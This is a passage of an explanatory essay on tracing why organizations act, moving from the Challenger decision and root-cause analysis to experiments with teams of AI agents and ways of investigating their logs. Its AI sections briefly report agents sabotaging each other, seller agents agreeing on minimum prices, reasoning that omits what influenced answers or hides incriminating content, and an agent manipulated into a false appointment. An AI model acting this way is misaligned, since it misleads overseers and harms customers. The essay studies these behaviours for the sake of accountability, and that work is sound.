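The rules are better evidence. If managers had broken them to keep flying, their actions should conflict with the procedures then in force. In the cases Vaughan checked, they didn't, so the claim of rule-breaking failed a hoop test. Vaughan had expected the opposite result, so wishful reading is unlikely to explain this one. However, a manager who thought the shuttle was unsafe could still have completed every form correctly.

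Evidence of what people believed therefore matters more. According to Times Higher Education, Vaughan's book argues that focusing on managers distracted people from what engineers and managers had done together in the years before the launch. In August 1985, for example, Thiokol told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying if technicians did certain checks on the joints. Thiokol made that judgement five months before the disaster, so hindsight can't have biased it.

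But a few weeks before that briefing, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned a vice-president in writing that the O-ring problem could cost lives. His memo is evidence against any version of Vaughan's account in which nobody saw the danger. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the organization had come to accept the risk through its formal reviews.

What happened the night before the launch is more open to dispute. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their advice at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published forty years after the disaster, presents Vaughan's findings but still says NASA pressured the managers. It also reports that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA that flying was unsafe. Much of the evidence about the teleconference is testimony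 from people who knew the crew had died and had reasons to defend their own part in the call.

These explanations don't have to exclude each other. Collier's *2019 Addendum* credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that mutual exclusion is only one of several ways rival explanations can be related. Pressure to keep flying could have influenced how much damage the engineers learned to accept, and then how managers responded to the warning about the cold. The archives provide strong evidence about why NASA was still flying with damaged O-rings in January 1986, but weaker evidence about why Thiokol changed its advice that night.

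After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, an inquiry reached conclusions about NASA similar to those about Challenger. This gives Vaughan's account some support, but she took part in the inquiry, so its report is not fully independent evidence.

### Why accident researchers reject a single root cause

AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a notice on an American patient safety website, calls Vaughan's book a model of root cause analysis on a system-wide scale. In root cause analysis, investigators keep asking why something happened until they find a cause whose removal should prevent it from happening again. But the notice names two general causes besides schedule pressure: knowledge was scattered among separate groups, and people explained away test results they didn't want.

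Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the point where investigators stop asking why is partly arbitrary. They may stop at something they know how to fix, or at a person they can blame. Her examples include the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Water had entered a tank of toxic chemicals. Some accounts blamed a worker who had washed out pipes without sealing them off, while the company blamed sabotage. But the refrigeration for the chemicals was off, and the tower meant to burn escaping gas was out of service. If the investigation had stopped at the worker, the plant could have replaced him and remained just as dangerous.

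Leveson instead reconstructs how an organization was supposed to control its hazards. She investigates who was responsible for keeping each hazard within limits, what information they received, and why their control failed. For Challenger, an investigator would need to find out what the officials who approved launches knew about O-ring damage, and what a worried engineer could do to stop a launch.

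Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, reconstructs what the people involved in an event knew, what they were trying to achieve and what they were paying attention to. He argues that investigators construct "the cause" by choosing where to look, and that in a complex system a disaster can grow out of ordinary decisions that seemed reasonable at the time.

The causes of an event don't depend on which ones an investigator emphasizes, even if that emphasis is arbitrary. The O-rings failed whatever an investigator prefers to write about, and NASA was right to have the joint redesigned. Someone can also still be responsible when the list of causes is long, though critics worry that nobody will be. A manager who ignores a clear warning may deserve blame even if many other things also had to go wrong.

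### What the records can't settle

Vaughan could reconstruct nine years of decisions because NASA documented its work thoroughly and the commission had the power to demand papers and testimony. Even so, she says the archive certainly doesn't contain all the evidence. Most organizations keep fewer records and discard some of the ones an investigator most needs.

When records have been lost, an investigator can infer less from not finding one. If every memo about the plant had survived, the absence of one from the finance director would lower the probability of the findings account from 50 to 20 per cent. But if the company deletes nine out of ten memos after a year, the chance of finding one from the director is only 0.08 on the findings account and 0.02 on the dinner account, and its absence lowers the probability only to about 48 per cent. If the memo does turn up, it is as strong evidence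 as before, provided the company deletes memos without regard to their contents.

Several routes can also lead to the same outcome and leave similar records. Perhaps the company's bank demanded the closure as a condition of a loan, and the finance director wrote the memo for the bank. If this third account started out as likely as each of the other two, and the memo also had a probability of 0.8 under it, the probability of the findings account would fall from 80 to 44 per cent. Fairfield and Charman advise starting the calculation again whenever a new rival appears. Humphreys and Jacobs reply that investigators don't have to list every alternative, provided they can estimate how likely the evidence would be if their account were false. Investigators would find it hard to make that estimate for the plant if they hadn't thought of the bank.

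A causal history has no natural beginning. Vaughan started with the eve of the Challenger launch and ended up going back to 1977. She could have gone back further, to the budget constraints under which NASA chose the shuttle's design in the early 1970s. An investigator asking why Thiokol changed its advice could reasonably begin with the forecast of cold weather, but one asking why NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings would have to begin no later than 1981, when engineers first found the damage after a flight.

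## Do AI agents make an organization's choices more deliberate or more emergent?

AI agents work by reading and writing text, so an organization they run may leave an even fuller archive than NASA did. One might also expect its choices to be more deliberate, because the owner writes the goal into a prompt (the instructions an agent starts from), the agents often write a plan before they act, and a designer can fix each agent's role in advance.

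Waites argues in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) that designers can control agents more tightly than employers can control staff. An employee can break a rule against opening certain files, but a programmer can leave an agent with no way to open them. Waites built a document-writing system on this principle. One agent writes a draft, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to them. The checking agent classed 52 per cent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated, meaning they needed revision.

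AI agents could instead make an organization's choices more emergent, with an overall result arising from many small actions without anyone having considered it. Hundreds of agents can work at once, each acting only on the text in its own context. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. Owners can also copy, stop or reassign agents at any time.

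Something like this happened in Waites's system despite its strict design. In one task, the system had to review literature using only raw search transcripts, and at first it made up content. Over five rounds of criticism, it moved towards refusing the task and suggesting alternatives, though no agent had an instruction to refuse. The study covered 474 tasks but didn't compare the system with a looser design, so it isn't clear how much the structure contributed.

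Experiments on agent teams partly support both predictions. Agents usually work towards a written goal, but their combined work often has effects that none of them considered, particularly when no agent is responsible for the whole.

### How closely do agent teams resemble organized anarchies?

Teams of AI agents share the unclear goals, unclear methods and changing participants of an organized anarchy to different degrees.

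Writing goals down makes each one clearer but doesn't make them consistent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents had clear but incompatible instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work, whichever model they ran on. Some newer models handled the conflict better, and 98 per cent of runs with one of them, Mythos 5, ended in a truce.

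Agents can also misunderstand how their organization gets results, even if they have broad general knowledge. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) describes an agent that ordered 120 eggs for the café it was running, although the café had no stove. When staff objected, the agent suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

The share of agents that take part in a group's work varies a great deal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person but share a resource. In one of its four environments, the agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The larger teams had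 different jobs, so size may not explain the whole drop. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) found that about 45 per cent of agents in groups of 256 sat out a task.

Which agents took part helps explain the result, and nobody chose them. For an investigator, the effect is similar to that of fluid participation in the garbage can model, although the idle agents weren't busy with something else.

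### Orders sent before the message arrived

The effect of timing was clearest in another of Paliskara and colleagues' environments, where personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip. In each scenario, one person made a special request, such as for only a side dish, and the group's order or booking either honoured it or didn't.

Among team runs that ended in an order or booking, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order or booking in 94 to 99 per cent, depending on the model. But it entered that agent's context in time in only 47 to 67 per cent. The group honoured the request in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs where it entered the context in time, and in only 19 to 36 per cent of the rest.

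Often, when the diner got a full meal, the agent had no reason for refusing the request, because it had placed the order before reading the message. Paliskara and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating failed runs and blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages. Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of these runs, compared with 46 per cent of runs repeated without the block. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. Few field studies of human organizations can test the effect of timing this directly.

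Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. The group then had an identifiable decision-maker, but that agent could still act before reading the request.

### Nobody tested the whole program

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

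These goals conflict. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95 per cent means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

A program that met the cost target could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. Any finished program therefore trades off lives against money, whether or not an agent has thought about how to weigh them.

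The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. With two less capable models, the difference was 5 points or less.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and each coder tended to work only on its own part. Teams tested the assembled program less often than single agents did. They also found fewer harmful results and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across all the models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

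If no agent runs the assembled program, nobody has chosen how many sepsis cases it misses, even though the manager's plan and the instructions for every part are recorded. If a single agent sees the missed cases and doesn't change the program, it has made a choice about them.

The most useful single change was to have the manager name one coder as safety lead, with authority to alter any file. This raised the share of cases caught to about 26 percentage points above the ordinary team's. Adding a written safety specification brought the improvement to 32 points. The specification alone added about 15 points but didn't make agents test more, so it probably just made them more cautious. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

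The results for the safety lead are stronger evidence than the 84 per cent figure, because the researchers controlled who was responsible. The 84 per cent figure relies on a reading of the transcripts by another model, whose input included how each run had turned out. This could have biased its findings, as hindsight biased Fischhoff's students, though it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was only 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently helped explain it for only one model. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

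### Patterns that come from the model

When many employees act alike, a shared plan or imitation is a likely explanation, but agents may act alike because they run on the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their separate copies of the code the same name.

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. An investigator could find a deliberate agreement in the first case but not in the second, even though the results were similar.

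Acting alike can also waste resources. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs if at least six asked one service and at least two asked another. In some groups, all the agents received the same random number, and in others each agent received a different one. With two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate either way, but groups whose members had different numbers did markedly better. A shared number can send every agent to the same service, a problem that studying the agents one at a time would miss.

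In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for convergence over a longer period. They had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a set topic, and repeated this 15 times across five models. The models' vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed within a narrow range, and separate conversations remained fairly similar. None of 13 kinds of intervention reliably fixed this. With one model, raising the randomness of word choice to its highest setting increased the vocabulary about 36-fold but narrowed the range of meaning.

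An organization's overall direction may therefore be less erratic than one might expect from random word choice. The convergence was emergent, since nobody had asked for it, but it was much more predictable than an accident of timing. It also appeared when a single model responded only to its own writing, so interaction between agents may not be the cause. A business is less isolated than these conversations because customers and suppliers keep bringing it new information.

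### A shop with an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes agents running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius ran the shop at a loss. For the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools. They also added an agent to make merchandise and a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

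The chief executive seemed to make the shop's pricing more deliberate. It announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that margins had to be at least 50 per cent. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But the chief executive approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. In Mintzberg's terms, the realized strategy was still generous even though the intended one was strict.

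Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to act more like a friend than a business. Claudius and its chief executive also ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots. Anthropic thought the shop might have made money despite its chief executive.

A less dramatic change worked better, which was to have Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It had tended to quote a low price and quick delivery as soon as a customer asked for a new product. After Anthropic gave it this instruction, its quotes had higher prices and longer waits but were more realistic. A procedure like this makes a decision easier to identify because it creates a point at which the agent has to consider the cost before committing the shop to a price.

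At another point, staff were voting on a name for the chief executive. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company supported "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested, and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, although the vote was about a name, and the people overseeing the project had to reverse the appointment.

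Project Vend is a useful record of how such things happen, but it can't show how common they are. It was one small business, many of its customers were trying to trick it, and Anthropic changed several things at once. Even with full access to the system, Anthropic wasn't entirely sure why the shop had sold hats with its own brand name so cheaply.

### Does AI need to understand how a firm works?

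A company that wants agents to take over its work might first find out how people do it now. Ruthanne Huising studied employees whose job was to map what their company did, from raw materials to finished goods. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, recounts in his newsletter One Useful Thing that they found processes whose output nobody used, semi-official ways of getting things done and much duplicated effort. Some hoped that someone at the top knew about this. When a manager showed him the map, the chief executive put his head on the table and said it was even worse than he had imagined.

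The map is good evidence that nobody had designed the company's operations as a whole, but weaker evidence that the individual steps had no reasons. For example, two departments may check the same invoice because one of them once missed a fraud, and the map wouldn't show that.

Mollick asks whether AI has to understand such processes at all. He draws on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with enough computing power tend to beat systems built on human expertise. AlphaZero, for instance, learned to beat people at chess by playing against itself. By analogy, a company might define a good sales report, train agents to produce one, and let them work out for themselves how to do it within the organization.

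In his own small comparison, Mollick gave a charting task to Manus, an agent with elaborate handwritten instructions, and to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained by rating results. When he asked for a spreadsheet, ChatGPT agent's worked and Manus's had errors. He allows that real organizations may prove too messy for training on rated results. This training also depends on someone being able to recognize a good result, which is easier for a spreadsheet than for fair treatment of suppliers.

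Training agents on outcomes could leave an organization with fewer reasons to reconstruct. Suppose a company rates its agents' sales reports for clarity. The agents learn to leave out branches whose figures arrive late, because reports without gaps get higher ratings. The company had a reason for valuing clarity, but nobody decided to leave out those branches. The rating scheme caused the omission, and the company could test this by retraining the agents with a penalty for missing branches.

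An agent may still have a motivating reason if it notices each late branch and leaves it out to keep the report tidy. Its written reasoning would help settle whether it had one only if that reasoning is faithful, meaning it reports what actually produced the output.

An investigator of the processes in Huising's study could look for the employee who had set up a semi-official route and ask why. But an agent may have learned a habit from thousands of rated training attempts that nobody examined individually. Even the way agents divide their work may have no designer, since *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) proposes replacing fixed, manually designed arrangements with adaptive ones.

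### Design choices that push each way

Ranking goals makes an outcome more deliberate than only listing them. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' environments, four agents each tried to get their own user's software fix released before a deadline that left too little time to release them all. The teams put the more valuable fix first in only 19 to 49 per cent of pairs, compared with about half for a random order. A single agent serving all four users did so in 97 to 100 per cent. When the researchers gave a team of Opus 5 agents the release manager's priorities, the team delivered slightly more value than the single agent, even without a leader. They ran few of these tests, but the result suggests that an owner can influence the whole outcome by deciding in advance which goals take priority.

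A written rule has little effect if agents don't consult it. Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna needed a reminder to look up the policy before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces such rules. When a team of coding agents keeps running into the same problem, its members can propose a rule that names the problem and the evidence for it. Once the rule is approved, the system applies it to whoever holds the relevant role. This process turns a pattern that emerged from past work into a deliberate policy with a recorded reason. In tests on new agents with no memory of the earlier team, the software they built scored 25.4 per cent for correct behaviour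 when they worked without the rules, 34.6 per cent when they could read the rules, and 41.2 per cent when the system also enforced them.

Owners may also get better results by leaving some choices to the agents. Dochkina ran about 25,000 tasks with different ways of organizing agents. In the best arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order, read what earlier agents had finished and chose their own roles. An AI judge rated the results 14 per cent higher than when a coordinator assigned the roles, and 44 per cent higher than when all the agents chose independently at the same time. Eight agents invented 5,006 different roles. An owner who cares mainly about results might therefore give up some control over who does what, along with a record of why each agent had its job.

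These experiments measured safety, quality or the value of completed work, none of which directly shows whether an outcome was deliberate. A better test would record how the owner ranks the goals and what result each agent expects, then compare both with what happens over many runs. Researchers would also need to give teams of people the same tasks, because even if many of the agents' outcomes are not deliberate, people may produce more of that kind. Most of the experiments were also too short to show whether small changes build up over time, as the museum's cuts did.

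## Do AI agents' records show why their organization acted?

Suppose an AI-run furniture shop stops buying from a chair maker. An hour earlier, the agent that handles returns had sent the buying agent a message about three broken chairs. If the owner wants to know whether the message affected the decision, she can read what the buying agent wrote while it worked, or ask it afterwards. Because the agent is software, she can also run it again without the message and see whether it makes the same decision.

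### What agents write while they work

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The buying agent's reasoning might mention the broken chairs, or it might only compare prices. Either would be good evidence if the reasoning accurately described what produced the output.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning faithfully reported what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion about the answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a hint when it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily reliable.

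Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download. How often they mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to mention a hint that presented an answer as one they had already given, at 35.5 per cent. Agents in a business often read their own earlier choices, so their reasoning may understate how much those choices influenced them. A keyword search found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning acknowledged the hints, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. If the shop keeps the messages its agents send but not their reasoning, it could lose much of the evidence.

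These percentages are rough because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Answering an exam question with a planted hint is also much simpler than choosing a supplier.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. If the buying agent has to add up a year of refunds, the sums it writes down probably did produce the total. But a model can go on writing long after it has settled on an answer. Newer models aren't always easier to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

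### What agents say when someone asks later

A model's later explanation of its work can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the total, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own problem-solving strategies during training. Claude may have learned to describe addition separately, from explanations that people had written. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly explained their choices by drawing on general beliefs about what causes such choices.

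The owner could instead give the buying agent's log to a different model and ask that model for an explanation. The buying agent's own explanation is more useful only if the agent has privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider with the same log lacks.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for privileged access in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, but the other model, trained on the same data, predicted that behaviour just as well. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) did find privileged access in frontier models, the most capable ones available, though the ability did not carry over easily from one task to another.

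Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a fair test of introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two tests that had seemed to show it. In one, models predicted labels based on their own internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well. In the other, models could not reliably tell whether researchers had tampered with their internal states or with the input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal states.

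Asking can also change what the owner wants to measure. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking a model to rate its internal state on a numerical scale changed that state. If the owner asks the buying agent to rate how worried it was about the chairs, the rating may partly reflect her question.

Looking inside the model may not help much yet. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading another model's internal activity, but none made it better at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter that model's behaviour. For now, the owner should probably treat the buying agent's explanation as a suggestion about what to test.

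### Finding the step that went wrong

When a team of agents fails at a task, an investigator may need to know which agent was responsible and at which step. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of logs from failed runs. Experts had agreed on the decisive mistake in each run, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have let the team succeed. Researchers can use the collection to test whether an automated method identifies the same agent and step.

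The best step-level results on Who&When come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Their method, EMFA, traces how a mistake spreads to later steps or keeps agents stuck in a loop. It then asks a model which correction would have prevented the failure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for teams that people designed and teams that software assembled.

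| Method | Agent, designed teams | Step, designed teams | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Model reads the whole log at once (2025) | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

In 2025, a model that read the whole log could often name the right agent but was hardly better than chance at finding the right step. It did worse on the assembled teams. EMFA does much better but still misses at least half of the steps. *ASCon* (2026) reports accuracy of 82 per cent for agents and 64 per cent for steps on a different set of coding, mathematics and agent tasks.

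These scores measure agreement with experts who judged the effect of a correction without testing it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. *Who&When Pro*, a successor with 12,326 failures, avoids this problem by exactly repeating the start of a successful run and then inserting a mistake, so its creators know what went wrong.

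A failure may also have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They could verify a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task, so the researchers had to label the stopping point, which is usually near the end. On the data they tested, a rule that always named the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. A high score on such data may therefore be weak evidence that a method can identify why the agents failed.

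### Running the agents again

If an engineer has saved an AI agent's model, the text in its context, and the state of its tools, they can start any number of copies from the same moment, with nothing carried over from the other runs. A human committee can't repeat a meeting this way, because its members remember what they read and said the first time.

Karvonen and colleagues used reruns to find out why Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, kept misreading a code function called randomNum. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". The model claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returned numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had misled it. A complete investigation usually involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about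 $1 to $2.

The furniture shop's owner could do the same. Suppose she starts 100 copies of the buying agent with the message about broken chairs and 100 without it. The agent drops the chair maker in 70 of the first set and 20 of the second, so the message raised the chance by about 50 percentage points. The margin of error, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.12

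The true effect is therefore probably between 38 and 62 points.

She can also estimate how likely it is that the message changed the original decision. For every 70 times the agent drops the maker after reading the message, it would have dropped it without the message at most 20 times. At least 50 of the 70 therefore depended on the message, so there is at least a 71 per cent chance that the original decision did too. The chance is higher if the message sometimes persuades the agent to keep the maker when it would otherwise have dropped it.

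Other things besides the message influenced the agent, since it dropped the maker in 20 runs without the message and kept the maker in 30 runs with it. The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the message mattered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe further tests, such as replacing the message with a harmless one of the same length, or keeping the words but changing the apparent sender. In one experiment they cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a false claim when it appeared to come from another source than when it appeared to come from their own reasoning. The owner could check whether the buying agent would have reacted the same way to a customer's complaint.

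Reruns can also show where a repair would work. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a model reads the log of a failed run in a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the moment before that step, substitute the new action and let the original agent continue, five times in all. They compare the success rate with the rate when the agent repeats its original action. Replacements from Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 points across 62 failures, though five of those failures were not repaired by any model.

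In one of these cases, the shop's agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Nine models proposed a better email, which led to success in four or five of five reruns, compared with one with the original email. Two other models proposed looking up an order nine steps earlier, which led to success in three of five reruns, compared with none without the lookup. Since both changes helped, a report that named only one of them as "the" mistake would be incomplete. Canale and Soulis accept that a repair can work without correcting the earliest cause.

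### What can go wrong with a rerun

A single successful rerun proves little, because agents behave partly at random. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. The owner's 100 runs with the message are therefore as important as the 100 without it.

The copies may also differ from the original in ways that nobody notices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test system that had no AI model and whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The researchers had not saved the system's place in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved it, every copy matched the original. Exact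 repetition may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers. The owner doesn't need it to compare two sets of 100, but she does need copies that are as likely as the original to drop the maker.

If the provider has since withdrawn or changed the model, she can only test a different one, which may not behave the same way. Canale and Soulis found 21 stable failures by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 20 tasks about late deliveries. A stronger model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced none on those tasks or on 50 similar ones.

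If each run costs 50 cents, testing one message with 200 runs costs $100. If the owner doesn't know which messages to test, she could spend $1 million testing every message in a log of 10,000 and still miss cases where two messages mattered only in combination. She would need to use the log and the agents' own explanations to choose a few messages to test.

The outside world is the hardest part to restore. A copy of the buying agent can't negotiate with the real chair maker as if the first conversation had never happened, so the owner would have to simulate the maker, and her results could depend on the simulation. Naagarajan and Streif tested a method that looks for failures in the text of conversations. When a different model simulated the customers, the method's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

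The owner also has to be clear about what she is removing. If she deletes the message but leaves the refunds in the accounts, the buying agent may still find out about the broken chairs. Her test would then measure the effect of the message, not of the chairs breaking.

### Which questions become easier

The owner of an AI-run shop with good logs and saved states can answer some questions much better than people in a human organization can. She can find out what the buying agent had read when it acted, which is how Paliskara and colleagues found that agents had placed orders before reading a diner's request. She can also estimate how often the agent would act the same way again, and test whether a new instruction would prevent it. The university's purchasing office could only infer from past behaviour whether its absent reviewer would have saved the piano tuner's contract.

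Reruns could test whether agents would have chosen a pattern they reached in small steps. If agents had run the museum, an investigator could show copies of them all ten cuts to its opening hours at the start and count how many accepted them all. Even if most did, that wouldn't show that the original agents had ever considered the cuts as a whole.

An agent's motivating reason may be no easier to establish than a person's. The buying agent might have dropped the maker because broken chairs could injure someone, or because refunds are expensive. The owner could rerun the agent with an added promise from the maker to pay for all refunds, and see whether the agent still dropped the maker. That would show how much the cost of refunds affected the outcome. But if that cost never appeared in the agent's reasoning, she still wouldn't know whether the agent had considered it or had only responded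 to words associated with it.

Slow changes that involve the outside world are also no easier to explain. If the shop drifted from furniture into office supplies over three years, the owner could retest individual choices but could not recreate three years of customers' responses to them. Rerunning the agents also wouldn't explain her own part in the change. If she had told them to favour repeat customers, an investigator would have to search her emails and ask her what she remembers to find her reason.
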